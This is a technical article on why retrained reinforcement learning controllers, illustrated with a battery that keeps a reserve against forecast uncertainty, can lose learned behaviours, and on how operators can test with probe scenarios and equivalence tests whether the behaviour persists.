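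Every copy of the image classifier learned from the same photographs, but in reinforcement learning a controller's actions determine what data it collects next, which adds another source of variation. In the credit-assignment example, a controller that sold on every uncertain evening caused a shortage in about 15% of training rounds. Over the first ten rounds, about 20% of such runs would have no shortage, while 18% would have shortages in three or more rounds. In the runs without a shortage, selling has only had good results, so the policy may come to sell almost every time before it has learned what a reserve is worth. In the runs with three or more, the controller has an early reason to try holding charge, and then collects more data on the results.

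### States that training rarely reaches

Policies from different training runs tend to differ most in situations that rarely occur. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled households that decide how much to spend and save while their incomes fluctuate. They trained the spending policy ten times, using 512 simulated paths of the economy each time. The ten policies were nearly identical at low and medium wealth but differed more at high wealth, which almost no simulated household reached.

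The spread between runs grew with fewer simulated paths, especially at high wealth, so two equally rich households could spend quite different amounts depending on which run had produced their policy. Adding paths reduced the spread but hardly changed the average policy. Like Amazon's inventory algorithm, this method calculates part of the slope exactly, so the differences in rare states could well be larger with PPO.

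Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, use a result from earlier work that explains why training puts so little pressure on these states. Suppose a task has $S$ states and $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If a policy makes the worst possible choice in a state that it reaches with probability $\delta$ at a given step, it loses at most $\delta H$ in expected return. Now ignore every state that no policy can reach with a probability above $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. Adding up the losses over all states and steps gives at most

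$$S \cdot H \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{SH^2} \cdot H = \varepsilon.$$

An algorithm can therefore choose arbitrary actions in all these states and still come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return.

The argument depends on the limit on rewards. A battery's penalty for a blackout may be hundreds of times larger than its usual hourly income, so a rare state can still greatly affect the true expected return. But if training samples few blackouts, it still poorly determines how the policy behaves before them.

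### Identical behaviour, different networks

Two controllers can even behave identically under current conditions and still differ in ways that matter later. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied it in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a simulated taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel.

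One study computed an optimal policy for a taxi completing five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks with different seeds to imitate it. It used a program to calculate every state each policy could reach and how likely that state was, rather than observing sample trips. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, but the networks differed in how strongly each input, such as the fuel level or the taxi's position, influenced their choices.

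The researchers then took five networks that had behaved identically and increased the number of jobs. With six jobs, three still always succeeded, but the other two succeeded 87.5% and 50% of the time. With seven jobs, the success rates were 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. With eight, only one network succeeded, 23% of the time. A majority vote among the five networks always succeeded with seven jobs but never with eight.

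Gross and colleagues trained these policies by imitation rather than from a reward, and they didn't test whether the influence of particular inputs predicts which networks fail. Some networks may have failed simply because training never determined what to do after the fifth job. Either way, networks that behaved identically under the old conditions behaved differently under the new ones. An operator might compare an old and a new battery controller over a year of past data and find that they hold the same reserve every evening. The comparison would not reveal whether one controller was using the forecast's uncertainty and the other the time of day.

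### Algorithms that return the same policy

Some theorists have tried to remove the variation by designing algorithms that return exactly the same policy each time. In the usual definition, an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is *$\rho$-replicable* if

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal{A}(S_1;\xi) \neq \mathcal{A}(S_2;\xi)\right] \le \rho.$$

Here the two runs use separate samples of data, $S_1$ and $S_2$, from the same source, but share a seed $\xi$, which is a string of random numbers.

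The method depends on the runs sharing random numbers. Suppose two runs estimate the best reserve as 16.2 and 16.6 units. Each run divides the possible reserves into intervals four units wide and replaces its estimate with the midpoint of the interval that contains it. The shared random numbers determine where the intervals begin. The two runs get different answers only if a boundary falls between 16.2 and 16.6, which happens with probability 0.4/4, or 10%. If each run placed its intervals independently, the answers would almost never match exactly.

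Rounding moves each estimate by at most two units, which raises the cost of an evening with $\sigma = 10$ by about 2%. Runs can diverge because the objective is flat, and for the same reason, making them agree again raises the cost only slightly.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rounding. Earlier guarantees applied only to problems small enough to list every state and action. The paper extends them to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Its method fits a regression with a single best solution, so with enough data two runs produce almost the same weights, and rounding makes the weights identical.

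Neural networks have no single best set of weights, so two training runs can end with weights that are far apart but work equally well, and rounding cannot make them match. Eaton and colleagues report experiments in which their ideas made neural policies more consistent, but they have no proof for such policies, so the guarantees don't cover the kind of controller that PPO produces for a battery.

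Replicability also requires more data. For problems with a short horizon and finitely many states, Hopkins and colleagues give an algorithm that needs data proportional to the square of the number of states, whereas ordinary algorithms need data proportional to the number itself. They also prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Halving $\rho$, the permitted chance of a mismatch, quadruples their upper limit on the data needed.

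Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* that even a replicable algorithm can return a different policy for every seed. They study a guarantee that, with high probability, every run returns a policy from one fixed list, even if the runs don't share a seed. A list with a single entry would be ideal but is impossible even for some simple problems. They also prove a minimum length for the list when the permitted errors are very small. For the hardest problems with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 96 steps, this minimum is 300,000 policies.

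Their method includes a rule for near-ties. Among the actions whose estimated value is close enough to the best, the algorithm takes the first in a fixed order, so small estimation errors rarely change the choice. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule also made some practical algorithms more stable. But the stable choice may not be the one the operator wants. If "sell" comes before "hold" in the order, the algorithm will consistently sell when the two are nearly tied, and every run will lack the reserve.

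All these guarantees also assume that both runs learn from the same environment, so they don't cover retraining on data from a new year when prices or forecasts behave differently.

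## Which changes at retraining can remove the behaviour?

A routine update usually changes more than the random seed, and each change can remove the extra charge that a battery controller holds on uncertain days. Sometimes holding less is correct, for example because shortages now cost less. In other cases the reserve is still worth its cost, but the update has either changed what training rewards or prevented the controller from learning to hold the reserve.

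### A calm training period

Suppose that keeping a low reserve leads to a shortage on one day in 200. The chance that a 60-day sample contains no shortage is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{60} \approx 0.74.$$

A controller trained on the last two months therefore has about a three in four chance of never incurring the penalty, in which case the only effect of a reserve that appears in its data is lost sales. A longer simulation doesn't help if it replays the same 60 days. The data would have to cover about 600 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one shortage, and more if shortages cluster, as they do in storms.

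A short sample can also have the opposite effect. It has a 22% chance of containing exactly one shortage. When that sample is replayed in training, the controller encounters a shortage on one day in 60, more than three times the true rate, and learns to hold too much in reserve. The size of the reserve then depends largely on whether the sample happened to include a shortage.

The data alone can't show whether a smaller reserve is a mistake. Sixty days without a shortage are consistent with any shortage rate up to about one day in 20, at the usual 95% confidence level. The controller should hold less if a new power line has made shortages nearly impossible, but not if the weather was just mild during those days.

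One remedy is to add artificial disturbances to the training data. In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) trained a PPO controller for a 10 MWh battery on New York market data from 2018 and 2019. They injected disturbances to prices, load and carbon intensity, first at a rate of 5% and later 10%, and based the size of the disturbances on data from 2012 to 2017. Training on two years of data could therefore draw on a longer record. However, they didn't isolate the effect of the injected events, and their reward has no penalty for unmet demand, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method preserves a reserve.

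### Changed inputs

A policy cannot respond to forecast uncertainty if the input that indicates it is removed, however well the policy is retrained. Such an input is easy to remove by accident. In Chen and colleagues' controller, 48 of the 60 inputs are forecasts of price and net load, but no input gives the expected error of those forecasts. The closest is a measure of price volatility, which an engineer might drop as redundant because the price is already an input.

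Rescaling an input is mainly dangerous when the old weights stay in use. Suppose the controller follows the newsvendor rule and reserves 1.645 times $\sigma$, and a new version of the forecasting software outputs $\sigma$ at half its former scale. The controller then reserves 8 units when it needs 16, and shortages rise from 5% of evenings to about 21%. Automatic scaling can cause a similar error. If the software divides $\sigma$ by its recent average, a year in which every forecast is twice as uncertain produces the same inputs as an ordinary year. A controller retrained from scratch can learn the new scale in the first case, but it can't learn to respond to the overall level of uncertainty in the second, because the inputs no longer contain it.

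More accurate forecasts should reduce the reserve, from 16 units to about 12 if $\sigma$ falls from 10 to 7. But if a controller holds less reserve than before at the same $\sigma$, better forecasts can't be the reason.

A controller can also depend on the type of forecast it trained with. Chen and colleagues kept their trained policies fixed and changed only the forecasting method. With three methods based on daily and weekly patterns, the policies earned between $17.74 and $18.12 a week in a period of small price differences. With a persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest value will continue, they earned $8.91. The earnings of a conventional optimiser that planned 24 hours ahead fell by less, from $22.74 to $16.71. These figures measure profit, so the effect on stored charge is unknown. They do show that replacing a forecast supplier can change a controller's results considerably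 without retraining.

### Changed settings

Some settings change which policy is best. In the credit-assignment example, a sale earned 10 cents and led to an expected penalty of 32 cents. When the shortage came 24 hours after the sale, selling was the best action at a $\gamma$ of 0.98. The incentive to hold disappears once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.988.

Shortening the time step can also remove the behaviour, even if $\gamma$ stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and quarter-hour steps, holding is worth 14 cents more than selling. With five-minute steps, the advantage shrinks to 3.5 cents because the penalty is now 288 steps away. With one-minute steps, the discounted penalty is less than half a cent, and selling is clearly better.

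Clipping rewards, which means limiting their size, has a similar effect. Programs often do this to make learning more stable, as Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did for one of their two game-playing agents in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. If a battery program limits each reward to between −1 and 1 dollar, a $4 penalty becomes $1 and the expected penalty falls to 8 cents. The sale earns 10 cents, so even a perfect learner would sell.

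Normalising rewards can also make the penalty too small to outweigh the sale. Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the size of recent rewards. Suppose this estimate is a root mean square in which the newest reward has a weight of 1%, and rewards have recently been around 10 cents. A 10-cent sale then counts as 1. When a $4 penalty arrives, it immediately raises the estimate to 41 cents, so the penalty counts as 9.7 instead of 40. Since the penalty has an 8% probability, its expected value is 0.78, which is less than the 1 gained from the sale.

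A lower $\lambda$ or a shorter stretch of recorded data usually leaves the best policy unchanged but can keep training from finding it. A low $\gamma$ or a clipped penalty changes the objective, so training can succeed completely and still produce a controller that keeps no reserve, even though the operator's real costs haven't changed.

### New terms in the reward

Designers often add terms for battery wear or smooth operation after they have seen a controller work. Such a term can have a large effect even when its coefficient looks small. Chen and colleagues compared two optimisers that used the same forecasts, but only one counted a wear cost of $10 per megawatt-hour moved. In the period when price differences were small, the optimiser that ignored wear moved 77 MWh per two-week window and lost $686 after wear costs were deducted. The optimiser that counted wear moved 2.7 MWh and earned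 $23.

A penalty on energy moved can raise or lower the reserve, since it discourages both selling stored energy and refilling the battery afterwards. A penalty for keeping the battery full, which some designers add because high charge ages the cells, directly discourages holding a reserve. In the newsvendor example with $c=1$ and $p=20$, an extra penalty of 1 per reserved unit reduces the best reserve from 16 to 13 on calm evenings and from 33 to 26 on uncertain ones.

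Smoothness terms threaten the response to uncertainty in particular, because they penalise changing the reserve. Suppose half of all evenings are uncertain, in random order, and the new term charges $\kappa$ for every unit by which the reserve differs from the previous evening's. Raising the reserve on uncertain evenings now also costs $\kappa$ when the controller changes level, which happens on half of all evenings. The best reserves then satisfy

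$$P(e > r_{\text{calm}}) = \frac{c-\kappa}{p}, \qquad P(e > r_{\text{uncertain}}) = \frac{c+\kappa}{p}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the best reserves are 20 and 29 units instead of 16 and 33, so the gap between them shrinks by 44%. At about $\kappa = 0.9$ the gap disappears and the best policy holds 26 units every evening. This charge is less than a twentieth of the penalty for a shortage, and it is not defined in terms of forecasts or reserves.

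The controller has again learned what the reward now implies. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer values smooth operation as highly as the new reward weights it. The designer can't detect the loss by comparing returns from before and after the change, because the two reward formulas make them incomparable.

### Forgetting what the new data leave out

When training continues from the old weights, the new policy starts with the old policy's reserve but can still lose it. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update based on calm evenings also changes what the policy does on uncertain ones. If the new data contains no uncertain evenings, no later update corrects the change.

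*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object into place, pull a bolt out of a wall and push another object around a wall, in that order. Its initial policy could already do the last two tasks but not the first two. While it was learning the first two, it never reached the others, and after 100,000 steps its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. It eventually relearned that task with a different policy. Overall, starting from the trained weights was no better than starting from scratch.

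The researchers then stored situations from the original training and penalised the network for acting differently in them than it had before. With this penalty, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that forgetting caused the earlier failure, since the reward and the initial weights were the same.

Their experiments with the computer game NetHack include a closer parallel to a reserve. One level contains a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is valuable much later. The policy lost this skill during ordinary continued training, while it used strategies that brought rewards sooner. Keeping a reserve likewise has an immediate drawback and helps only later, if at all.

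Wołczyk and colleagues point out that even a slight change in the reward can start this process. Early updates adjust the policy to the new reward in common states. The policy rarely reaches other states during this time, so its behaviour in them deteriorates. For a battery, a small new wear cost and a calm year of data could together remove a reserve that is still worth keeping under the new reward.

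### Small updates that change many actions

Actions also change in states that training does visit regularly. Schaul and colleagues measured this effect, which they call *policy churn*, in two agents that play Atari games by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. The first agent learned from only 32 recorded transitions per update. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

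Late in training, each update still changed about 5% of actions even though scores had stopped improving, so most of these changes can't have been improvements. An operator who saves the controller after one update rather than the next may get a controller that acts differently in many states but earns about the same return.

Churn was lower when the best action had a larger advantage over the second-best. Behaviours that earn only slightly more reward than the alternatives, including a response to uncertainty that is worth little on average, are therefore more likely to change. But near-ties don't explain all the churn. Giving an agent extra actions with identical effects hardly increased it, so most switches were between actions that did different things.

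PPO limits how far an update should move the policy, but it doesn't prevent churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) explains that the limit applies only to the states in the current batch. Suppose a policy holds its charge on an uncertain evening with probability 0.6. With the common limit of 20%, PPO stops encouraging a reduction once the probability reaches 0.48. But updates on batches of calm evenings can push it below 0.48, because the uncertain evening isn't in those batches.

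Tang and Berseth added a penalty on churn, meaning changes in the policy's output for states outside the batch. On a simulated humanoid, with a network four times wider than usual, this raised PPO's average return from 2,998 to 4,831 over six seeds. The result shows that churn can harm learning, but they measured returns rather than whether particular habits survived. Schaul and colleagues found that churn also helps agents explore, and that performance collapsed in most games when they removed both random actions and most of the churn from the agent's behaviour.

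### Losing the ability to learn

A controller that no longer keeps a reserve could relearn to do so if the training data included shortages again. But after enough training, a network may learn poorly from any new data, a problem called *loss of plasticity*.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights kept growing. The results are averages over 100 and 30 runs, so the collapse wasn't due to a few unlucky seeds.

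Changes to the inputs alone can cause the problem. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a sequence of pole-balancing tasks that differed only in the noise added to the observations. The average score was 61.8 with ordinary continued training, 160.4 when they also reduced churn, and 266.1 when they penalised weights for moving away from their initial values. They attribute the problem to the network's responses to different inputs becoming more alike as training continues. An update for one input then changes the output for many others, which makes churn worse and learning less stable. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* describes the same two causes and proposes a different network structure to address them.

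More recent work suggests that loss of plasticity depends on the algorithm and the type of change. In *Forager* (2026), a test environment for continual learning, PPO lost plasticity, and pulling the weights towards their initial values prevented this completely. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values, had no severe loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that abrupt changes of task exaggerate the problem, and shows that networks can stay plastic when conditions change gradually. A battery's market may drift slowly for years and then change overnight with a new tariff, so its controller could face either kind of change.

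One run in the home-battery study took about three million steps, so an operator who kept training the same weights through ten yearly updates of that length would reach about 30 million, more than the walking robot took to collapse. With a different task and network, a controller could last much longer or fail sooner. Before a complete collapse, the operator might notice only that the controller, no longer adapting, keeps its old reserve when shortages become more expensive.

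### Old weights or a fresh start

According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. They compared this with continuing to train the old network, using an image-classification task that grew from 5 to 100 categories. Continuing from the old weights was better at first, but fell behind after 40 categories and ended with an accuracy 5% lower than training from scratch. So even if an operator's first few updates benefit from keeping the old weights, later ones may not.

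The choice between continuing training and starting fresh also affects which habits survive. Continued training tends to keep incidental habits, such as always charging at two in the morning, although churn may change them. After a fresh start, an operator can expect only the implied habits to return, and can expect the policy to keep a reserve only if the data contain shortages.

Retraining from old weights can also keep a reserve that is no longer appropriate. If better forecasts reduce $\sigma$ on uncertain evenings from 20 to 17, the best reserve falls from 33 units to 28. Keeping it at 33 raises the cost of those evenings by only about 4%, so the training signal to correct it is weak. Methods that protect old behaviour make this worse. Wołczyk and colleagues used such methods to raise the best neural-network score in NetHack from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, but they warn that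 the methods can stop a poor policy from improving.

### Choosing which policy to keep

Training saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the operator has to choose one. Performance often rises and falls during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two usual choices, the last policy and the one that did best in periodic tests, can be considerably worse than the best policy produced during the run. They recommend using a separate validation step to choose.

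More accurate validation finds the policy with the highest return in the validation period, which may be the wrong one to keep. If a low reserve leads to a shortage on one day in 200, a 31-day validation month has no shortage with probability 0.86. In such a month, holding more reserve lowers the return without preventing a shortage, so among otherwise equal checkpoints the one with the smallest reserve scores best. The more checkpoints the operator compares, the more likely one of them is to have almost no reserve and score best.

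Chen and colleagues scored each checkpoint on profit and on a stress test, and kept the one whose lower score was highest. If one checkpoint scored 20 on profit and 5 under stress, and another scored 18 and 15, they would keep the second, even though the first was more profitable. The two scores need comparable scales, because otherwise the same score will always be the lower one and the other will have no effect. They don't report which checkpoint they would have kept based on profit alone, so the benefit of their rule is unmeasured.

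The table lists the changes, with signs an operator could look for. A behaviour implied under the old reward may be lost because the policy fails to learn it during retraining or because the new conditions no longer imply it.

| Change | How it removes the behaviour | Warning sign | Behaviour at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm training data | Penalty rarely or never occurs | Few shortages or uncertain days in the training record | Implied and incidental |
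| Uncertainty input removed or rescaled | Policy can't tell uncertain days apart, or misjudges them | Same reserve on calm and uncertain days, or a shift in the input's range | Implied |
| Better forecasts | Smaller errors need less reserve | Less charge overall, but the same reserve at the same $\sigma$ | None wrongly lost |
| Lower $\gamma$, shorter time steps or clipped rewards | Penalty counts for less than the sale | Selling comes out ahead when recalculated with the new settings | Implied, even with perfect training |
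| Lower $\lambda$ or shorter recordings | Learning depends more on an inaccurate critic | Critic predicts the same return before and after a risky sale | Implied |
| Running reward normalisation | Rare penalties shrink more than ordinary income | Reward scale jumps after each shortage | Implied |
| New wear or smoothness term | Holding or varying the reserve costs more | Reserve varies less after the edit | Implied, if its benefit is small |
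| Continued training on narrower data | Updates for common states overwrite responses to rare ones | New policy departs from the old one on stored uncertain days | Implied and incidental |
| Any further updates (churn) | Each update changes actions in other states | Actions differ between neighbouring checkpoints with equal returns | Mainly incidental or weakly implied |
| Many updates from the same weights | Network stops learning well | Fresh runs outperform continued ones | Implied behaviour that must adapt or be relearned |
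| Fresh start | Old habits aren't inherited | Habits differ between new runs | Mainly incidental |
| Selection by average return | Quiet validation periods favour small reserves | Chosen checkpoint holds less than its rivals | Implied and incidental |

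## How can one tell whether the behaviour has persisted?

An operator can tell whether a retrained battery controller still holds more charge when forecasts are uncertain by varying only the uncertainty in tests and measuring the response. Comparing its return and average charge with the old controller's is not enough, because neither figure shows how the controller responds to uncertainty. The tests need a numerical measure of the behaviour and a pass mark chosen before training begins.

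### Expressing the behaviour as a number

"Holds more charge on uncertain days" is too vague to test. A more precise measure is the change in reserve per unit of forecast uncertainty, with the same starting charge, price, hour and mean forecast:

$$\beta = \frac{R(x,\sigma_2) - R(x,\sigma_1)}{\sigma_2 - \sigma_1}.$$

Here $x$ stands for everything that stays the same, and $R(x,\sigma)$ is the reserve the policy holds when it observes uncertainty $\sigma$. In the newsvendor example with $c=1$ and $p=20$, the best reserve is $1.645\,\sigma$, so the best policy has a $\beta$ of about 1.6. A policy that always holds the same reserve has a $\beta$ of zero, however large that reserve is.

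Most battery policies choose a charging rate rather than a reserve, so the operator also has to define $R$. A reasonable choice is the energy in the battery at the start of the evening peak, minus the energy needed to meet the mean forecast.

Estimates of $\beta$ from operating records can be misleading because other conditions change along with the uncertainty. Suppose uncertain evenings are also cold, with a mean demand forecast of 140 units, compared with 100 on calm evenings. A policy that always reserves 20% of the forecast, regardless of uncertainty, holds 28 units on uncertain evenings and 20 on calm ones. If $\sigma$ is 20 on uncertain evenings and 10 on calm ones, the estimated $\beta$ is 0.8. Comparing uncertain and calm evenings with the same mean forecast gives a $\beta$ of zero.

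A policy with a $\beta$ of 3.2 at high prices and zero at low prices may have the same average $\beta$ as one that always responds correctly, so the operator should keep the result for each situation. The correct response isn't always positive. In the grid model of Keske and colleagues, more uncertainty sometimes justified storing less, because a surplus was more likely than a shortage. The test should therefore cover only situations in which a shortage would cost more than a surplus.

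### Building probe scenarios

A *probe scenario* is a fixed test situation in which only one input varies, here the forecast uncertainty $\sigma$. The operator can take a recorded afternoon, set $\sigma$ to 10 and measure the reserve, then restore the original conditions and repeat the test with $\sigma$ at 20. Testing a few values in between would show whether the response levels off or reverses.

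Probe scenarios should be physically possible, because a network may behave strangely in impossible ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO controller to switch heaters in a simplified model of a submarine reactor's cooling loop. The controller turned on every heater when the two sides of the loop had very different temperatures. The loop's physics prevents such differences, so training did not select for a sensible response to them.

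But a situation can be possible even if it never occurred in training. In the earlier example, training forecasts were uncertain only in the evening, so a test with an uncertain morning forecast would show whether the policy responds to uncertainty or to the time of day.

The operator also has to change related inputs together. Vemula and Gajula's home-battery policy receives five forecasts of outage risk, and raising only one could create a contradictory observation. If a policy also receives readings from earlier hours, those have to change consistently too.

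The test must also leave the policy able to respond. A battery that is empty minutes before the evening peak can't build a reserve, whatever the policy does. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that a test no policy can solve provides no information about the policy being tested. It proposes choosing test cases that are useful for any policy, whereas most methods search for the weaknesses of a particular one. A retrained controller can then be given the same tests as its predecessor.

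*Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, runs every version on the same test set. It stores the set with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that changes to the set don't go unnoticed. It flags a regression when a result falls below a threshold chosen in advance. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The same approach would work for a controller's probe scenarios, although the pilot did not measure how often controllers regress.

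### Running full episodes

A response in one decision may not affect the outcome. A policy could charge faster when $\sigma$ rises and then sell the extra energy an hour later, leaving the reserve at the evening peak unchanged. The operator should therefore also simulate full episodes, for example from midday until the next morning.

The operator can test for the behaviour by changing only the value of $\sigma$ that the policy observes. Because the actual forecast errors stay the same, any difference in charge comes from the policy's response to that input. If the operator also increases the actual errors, the test shows whether the response prevents shortages.

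In either case, the operator should run the scenarios in pairs, with the same starting charge, prices and random numbers. For the second test, the simulator can draw one standardised error and multiply it by 10 in one run and by 20 in the other. Pairing removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with $\sigma$. If the reserve has a standard deviation of $s$ between evenings, and the two runs in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

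$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With $s=8$ and $n=30$, the standard error is 2.1 units if the evenings are unrelated ($\rho=0$) and 0.5 units if $\rho=0.95$. Dividing by 10, the change in $\sigma$, gives standard errors for $\beta$ of 0.21 and 0.05. Both designs use 60 simulated evenings.

### Choosing the pass mark

The operator should choose the pass mark before retraining. Otherwise, after spending weeks on a new controller and measuring a $\beta$ of 0.9, they may be tempted to accept that value.

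An operator can choose the minimum $\beta$ by looking at how much a weaker response reduces the savings. In the newsvendor example with $\sigma$ equally likely to be 10 or 20, a policy with the same average reserve gets about 90% of the full response's savings if its $\beta$ is 1.2, and about 70% if its $\beta$ is 0.8. An operator might therefore require at least 1.2. An upper limit of 2.0 would also exclude policies that respond too strongly.

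The right limits for $\beta$ depend on the costs. When a shortage costs 5 instead of 20, the best $\beta$ falls to 0.84, and a policy that had learned the correct response would fail a test that required 1.2. The operator should calculate the limits from the costs that apply to the new controller. Better forecasts alone don't require new limits, because $\beta$ measures the response per unit of uncertainty.

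### Two invented policies

This example compares two invented policies in the same newsvendor setting. Policy A holds 16.4 units on calm evenings and 32.9 on uncertain ones, while Policy B always holds 24.7. Half of the evenings are uncertain, so both have the same average reserve. Reserve and shortages cost 30.9 per evening under A and 35.4 under B, but suppose B makes up the difference by trading slightly better at other hours.

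| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reserve | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Total cost per evening | 619 | 619 |
| Evenings with a shortage | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Probe with $\sigma=10$: reserve | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| Probe with $\sigma=20$: reserve | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| Change in reserve per unit of $\sigma$ | 1.6 | 0 |
| Shortages on uncertain evenings | 5.0% | 10.9% |

Policies A and B have the same total cost and average reserve. In a year of operation, there would be about 18 shortages with A and 21 with B, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the probe distinguishes them immediately and shows what B lacks, whereas a difference in total cost could come from any part of B's behaviour.

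Looking only at uncertain evenings would help but would take much longer. In a year with about 180 such evenings, A would run short on about 9 and B on about 20, a difference only just large enough to distinguish them statistically.

### Showing that two policies respond alike

As with comparisons of return, failing to find a difference in $\beta$ between the old and new policies is weak evidence that the behaviour has persisted.

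An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The operator assumes that $\beta$ lies outside the acceptable range and concludes otherwise only if the data rule this out. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each limit of the range. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine delivers about as much of its active ingredient as the original.

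Suppose the old policy had a $\beta$ of 1.6, the acceptable range is 1.2 to 2.0, and the new policy's estimated $\beta$ is 1.4. With 30 unpaired evenings at each level of $\sigma$, the 90% interval runs from about 1.05 to 1.75. An ordinary test shows no significant difference from 1.6, but the new policy fails the equivalence test because its true $\beta$ could be below 1.2. With 30 pairs, the interval runs from 1.32 to 1.48. The ordinary test now shows a significant difference, but the policy passes the equivalence test because the difference is too small to matter.

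### One policy or the whole training procedure

These tests show whether a particular policy has the behaviour. To learn how reliably the training procedure produces it, the operator has to train several policies and test each one, because each training run is only one observation.

Suppose a run fails to produce the behaviour with probability $q$. If the runs are independent, all $n$ runs show it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

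$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If five runs all show the behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. This upper bound falls to 26% after ten successful runs, 14% after 20 and about 5% after 59. If one of ten runs fails, the bound is 39% rather than 26%.

The bound applies only to further runs of the same procedure, with the same data, reward, settings and software. Fifty-nine successes with last year's data don't show that the failure rate with this year's data is at most 5%.

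Some operators don't need such a bound. Someone who trains one controller a year can test it and train another if it fails. Even if 30% of runs fail, this takes about 1.4 runs on average. The failure rate matters more if controllers retrain automatically without anyone testing them, or if a researcher claims that an algorithm learns to keep reserves.

An operator who keeps training policies until one passes may select one that passed by chance. If a policy that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten such policies passes is about 40%. The operator should therefore test the chosen policy again on scenarios that were not used to select it.

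### The average run and the next run

Published results often don't show how much runs differ. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) trained controllers for a small simulated grid and plotted the average return and number of safety violations over 50 runs per method. The shaded bands show the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average. With 50 runs, it is about one seventh of the standard deviation between runs, so individual runs can lie far outside the band.

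Suppose 40 of 50 runs produce a $\beta$ of 1.6 and the other ten produce zero. The average is 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.10 to 1.46. No run lies inside this interval, and one run in five lacks the behaviour completely. Before deploying a controller from a single run, an operator needs to know about those ten failures, which a plot of all 50 values would show.

More test data doesn't reduce this variation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* makes this explicit by adding the variance between runs to the usual variance from testing:

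$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between runs for the two methods. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If both methods vary by one percentage point between runs, the total standard error for a comparison of one run from each can't fall below 1.4 points. A difference of one point is then inconclusive however large the test set is.

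### A one-run result, stated carefully

In *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management*, Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) show how to limit a claim from a single run. They trained a PPO controller for the microgrid of a simulated community of 1,000 Australian households with a battery and hydrogen storage. They used one seed to compare a version that received demand forecasts with one that didn't.

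The version with forecasts ended with an 8.3% higher reward and saved the community about A$326 more a year, or 33 cents per household. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They say a sound comparison would need several paired seeds, the same initial storage levels, results averaged over a final evaluation period, and tests of the fixed policy on new data.

They also do not claim that forecasts improved resilience. To test that, they would match starting conditions and measure outcomes such as unserved energy, the lowest state of charge and how long the storage could support the community in an outage.

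The forecasts for six and 12 hours ahead were less accurate than simply predicting average demand. Atef and colleagues suggest that the controller may have learned to ignore them, but note that confirming this would require a sensitivity analysis of the policy or tests with individual forecasts removed. One could use probe scenarios for the sensitivity analysis, changing only the 12-hour forecast and recording what the controller does.

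Even a high average charge in this microgrid would be poor evidence of an emergent reserve. The reward penalises unserved energy, but it also includes a small penalty for departures from a reference state of charge. The listed inputs include demand forecasts but no measure of their uncertainty, so the controller would have to infer it from something else.

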